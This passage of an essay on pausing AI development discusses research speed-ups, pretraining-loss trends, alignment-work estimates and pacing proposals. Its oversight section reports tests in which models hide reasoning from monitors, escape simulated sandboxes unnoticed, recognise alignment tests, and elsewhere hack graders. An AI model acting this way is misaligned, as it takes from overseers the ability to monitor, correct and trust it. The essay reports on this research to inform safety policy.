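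The doubling may have come from reinforcement learning, in which case the speed-up would not compound. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and then kept improving at a steady rate. Anthropic may have got the same boost a year later. This explanation fits the public scores well, but METR had access to private evidence and still attributed most of the present speed-up to AI.

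In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought takes a middle position that seems about right. He now expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he did before. But a shortage of compute for experiments might still limit progress to several times today's pace, and he calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable".

#### A sevenfold jump, and what might have caused it

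A second set of data looks more alarming. Before a model learns to follow instructions, its developer trains it to predict text, and pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. On 22 November OpenAI published the losses of its models since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, about seven times as fast.

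Broader measures of capability show no such break, so this doesn't mean that AI as a whole is improving seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis, offered on 5 December, that models may differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it.

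LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation that matters more for anyone planning a pause. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, while its researchers kept finding better methods and the company kept buying chips. When it fixed the problem early in 2026, it could use the new methods and chips all at once. If gw is right, the sevenfold jump has little to do with AI doing research and would be a real example of the jump that can follow a pause in training.

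### Spending a seven-month lead

Epoch AI's average gap of seven months falls within the range of recent estimates. If the United States has a seven-month lead and stops for six months while Chinese developers advance at the usual American pace, one month of its lead is left.

The Americans would keep more of their lead if only they have sped up. Seven months at twice the old pace is fourteen months of old-pace progress, so a Chinese company still working at the old pace would take fourteen months to cover it. After a six-month delay, the Americans would still be eight months ahead. But China has stayed about seven months behind for years, which suggests that its developers speed up when the Americans do, whether through their own work or by copying. It is therefore safer to plan on a lead of one month after the delay.

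How much alignment work fits into the six months depends on how much AI speeds it up. If AI had made all research five times faster, researchers could do thirty months' worth. METR's estimate that AI doubles the speed implies twelve months' worth, but that estimate is for improving models at well-specified tasks, and alignment isn't one. Researchers can tell that a training method is better from the model's score, but no score can show that a system smarter than they are will behave well once they stop checking it, so people have to do more of the alignment work themselves.

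Suppose AI does a share *a* of alignment work ten times as fast as people, and people do the rest at the old speed. The overall speed-up is then

1 / ((1 − a) + a/10)

| Share of alignment work that AI speeds up tenfold | Overall speed-up | Old-pace work in a six-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 | 7 months |
| 50% | 1.8 | 11 months |
| 80% | 3.6 | 21 months |
| 95% | 6.9 | 41 months |

The slower human work soon takes up most of the time. Even if AI does four fifths of the work at ten times human speed, the six months are enough for less than two years' worth of alignment work at human speed.

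Faster research doesn't in itself hurt alignment. If dangerous capabilities are 24 months away at the old pace, doubling the pace brings them to 12. In those 12 months, researchers still finish 24 months of alignment work if alignment research also doubles in speed, but only 12 if it doesn't speed up at all. So a slowdown is worth most when AI is helping capabilities research much more than alignment research. Laws, inspections and negotiations are even harder to speed up, so they lose the most time when progress doubles.

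#### Whether a few months matter

Nobody knows how much research alignment needs. One way to illustrate how much a delay could help is to assume that the work needed is equally likely to fall within each doubling between one month and a hundred years. Six months of work would then have about a 25% chance of being enough, a year about 35%, and ten years about 68%.

On these assumptions, the second six months of delay add ten percentage points to the chance of having enough time for alignment, while another six months after ten years would add less than one. A company that extended its delay from six months to a year would do as much good as a diplomat who made a ten-year agreement 23 percentage points more likely, where the alternative is a six-month delay. AI labor would also help, because a six-month delay that held 21 months' worth of work would be enough about 43% of the time.

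For someone who is sure that alignment takes at least five years of work, Plan C is nearly worthless, and only something like a treaty would leave enough time. This is close to MIRI's view. Aschenbrenner's optimism supports the opposite conclusion. If a few months of intensive work by AI systems will probably suffice, a short lead spent well is nearly as good as a long halt, and it doesn't require trusting Beijing.

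### Systems that are becoming harder to oversee

All of this assumes that people can tell whether the AI systems doing alignment research are doing it honestly. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British institute AISI defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. One useful kind of evidence is the reasoning a model writes down as it works.

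On 2 December 2026 AISI reported that this evidence is getting worse. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that "Alignment is not solved" and that this makes oversight more important. The technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

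*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Ifeng, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. Earlier models could only solve problems that would take such a student up to about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving particular things out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words.

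In another test, AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a model can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. But Mythos refused to try in 64% of the runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about one run in six. AISI was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

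These results show that the people in charge of an automated alignment project would have less evidence to work with each year, and AISI saw no sign that the trend would reverse by itself. A model that can do 40 minutes of thinking unseen could plan a subtle mistake in a safety test. The results don't show that models are secretly escaping.

Tests of behavior have a similar problem. In *Measuring alignment eval tells*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026) had AI investigators explore 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to distinguish the two kinds, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like bait. A model that can recognize an alignment test can behave well just for that test, so a government that lifted a pause because models had passed such tests might have learned very little about their alignment.

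In the calculation above, human checking is the slow step, so if people have to check more of what AI systems produce, less alignment work will get done in six months.

### Pausing early or late

Amodei's comparison of 2023's models to bacteria is the best-known version of the view that an early pause would do little for alignment. Researchers can't study how a much more capable system deceives people until one exists, so a year of alignment research on weak models may achieve less than a month on strong ones.

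Some safety methods require the system itself. Researchers at Anthropic describe a procedure in which they audit a model during training, look for the cause of any misalignment, rewind the training and try again. They repeat this until the model appears well aligned, or until it keeps failing in the same way and they have to change plans. They can practice on current models, but they can't carry out the procedure on a future model until they are training it.

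*Superintelligence Strategy* draws a related distinction between tame problems, which have clear boundaries and can be solved by experiment, and wicked problems, which have no clear boundaries and can't be solved that way. Getting current models to follow instructions is a tame problem, while steering a population of fast-changing AI systems as they do AI research is a wicked one. An early pause gives researchers time to work mostly on the tame problem.

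The argument for pausing later was stronger in 2023 than it is now. Recent models have attacked other companies' computers, tried to hack their own grader and escaped from test sandboxes, so researchers already have plenty of real misbehavior to study. AISI's findings also support pausing sooner, because researchers learn more about the danger from a stronger model but see less of its reasoning. The best time to stop would be when models are capable enough to help with alignment and people can still follow what the models are doing. That time may be about now, and it seems unlikely to last for many more generations of models.

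Stopping late also requires a pause to work on the first attempt. If AI were advancing at ten times the ordinary pace, a government that took a month to confirm a warning sign would let ten months' worth of ordinary progress go by. A short early pause would at least show whether companies obey and whether inspectors can detect it when they don't, even if alignment researchers learned nothing from it.

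#### Waiting for results instead of dates

The chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic have been discussing a way to avoid choosing a date. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed that companies use pretraining loss as a shared measure of progress. Kaplan (2026) summarizes the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a certain milestone.

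A pause of this kind lasts as long as the research takes, which is what most people who want more time for alignment are asking for. It could last a week or years, and AISI's findings suggest years are possible. If it did last years, companies under commercial pressure would have a strong reason to argue for an easier milestone.

The measure also has weaknesses. Loss leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. A company that had reached its limit could put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. It could also spend the wait finding better ways to train the next model and then jump ahead, as OpenAI may have done in 2026. Kaplan acknowledges such drawbacks and thinks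 a complete pacing system would have to deal with them.

Extending the limits to China would be harder still. Loss depends on the test text and on how a model divides words into pieces, so scores from different companies aren't directly comparable. OpenAI, for example, measured its models' loss on its own private code. American and Chinese companies would need a common test that none of them had trained on, and their governments would have to agree on what counts as understanding a model well enough to build the next one.
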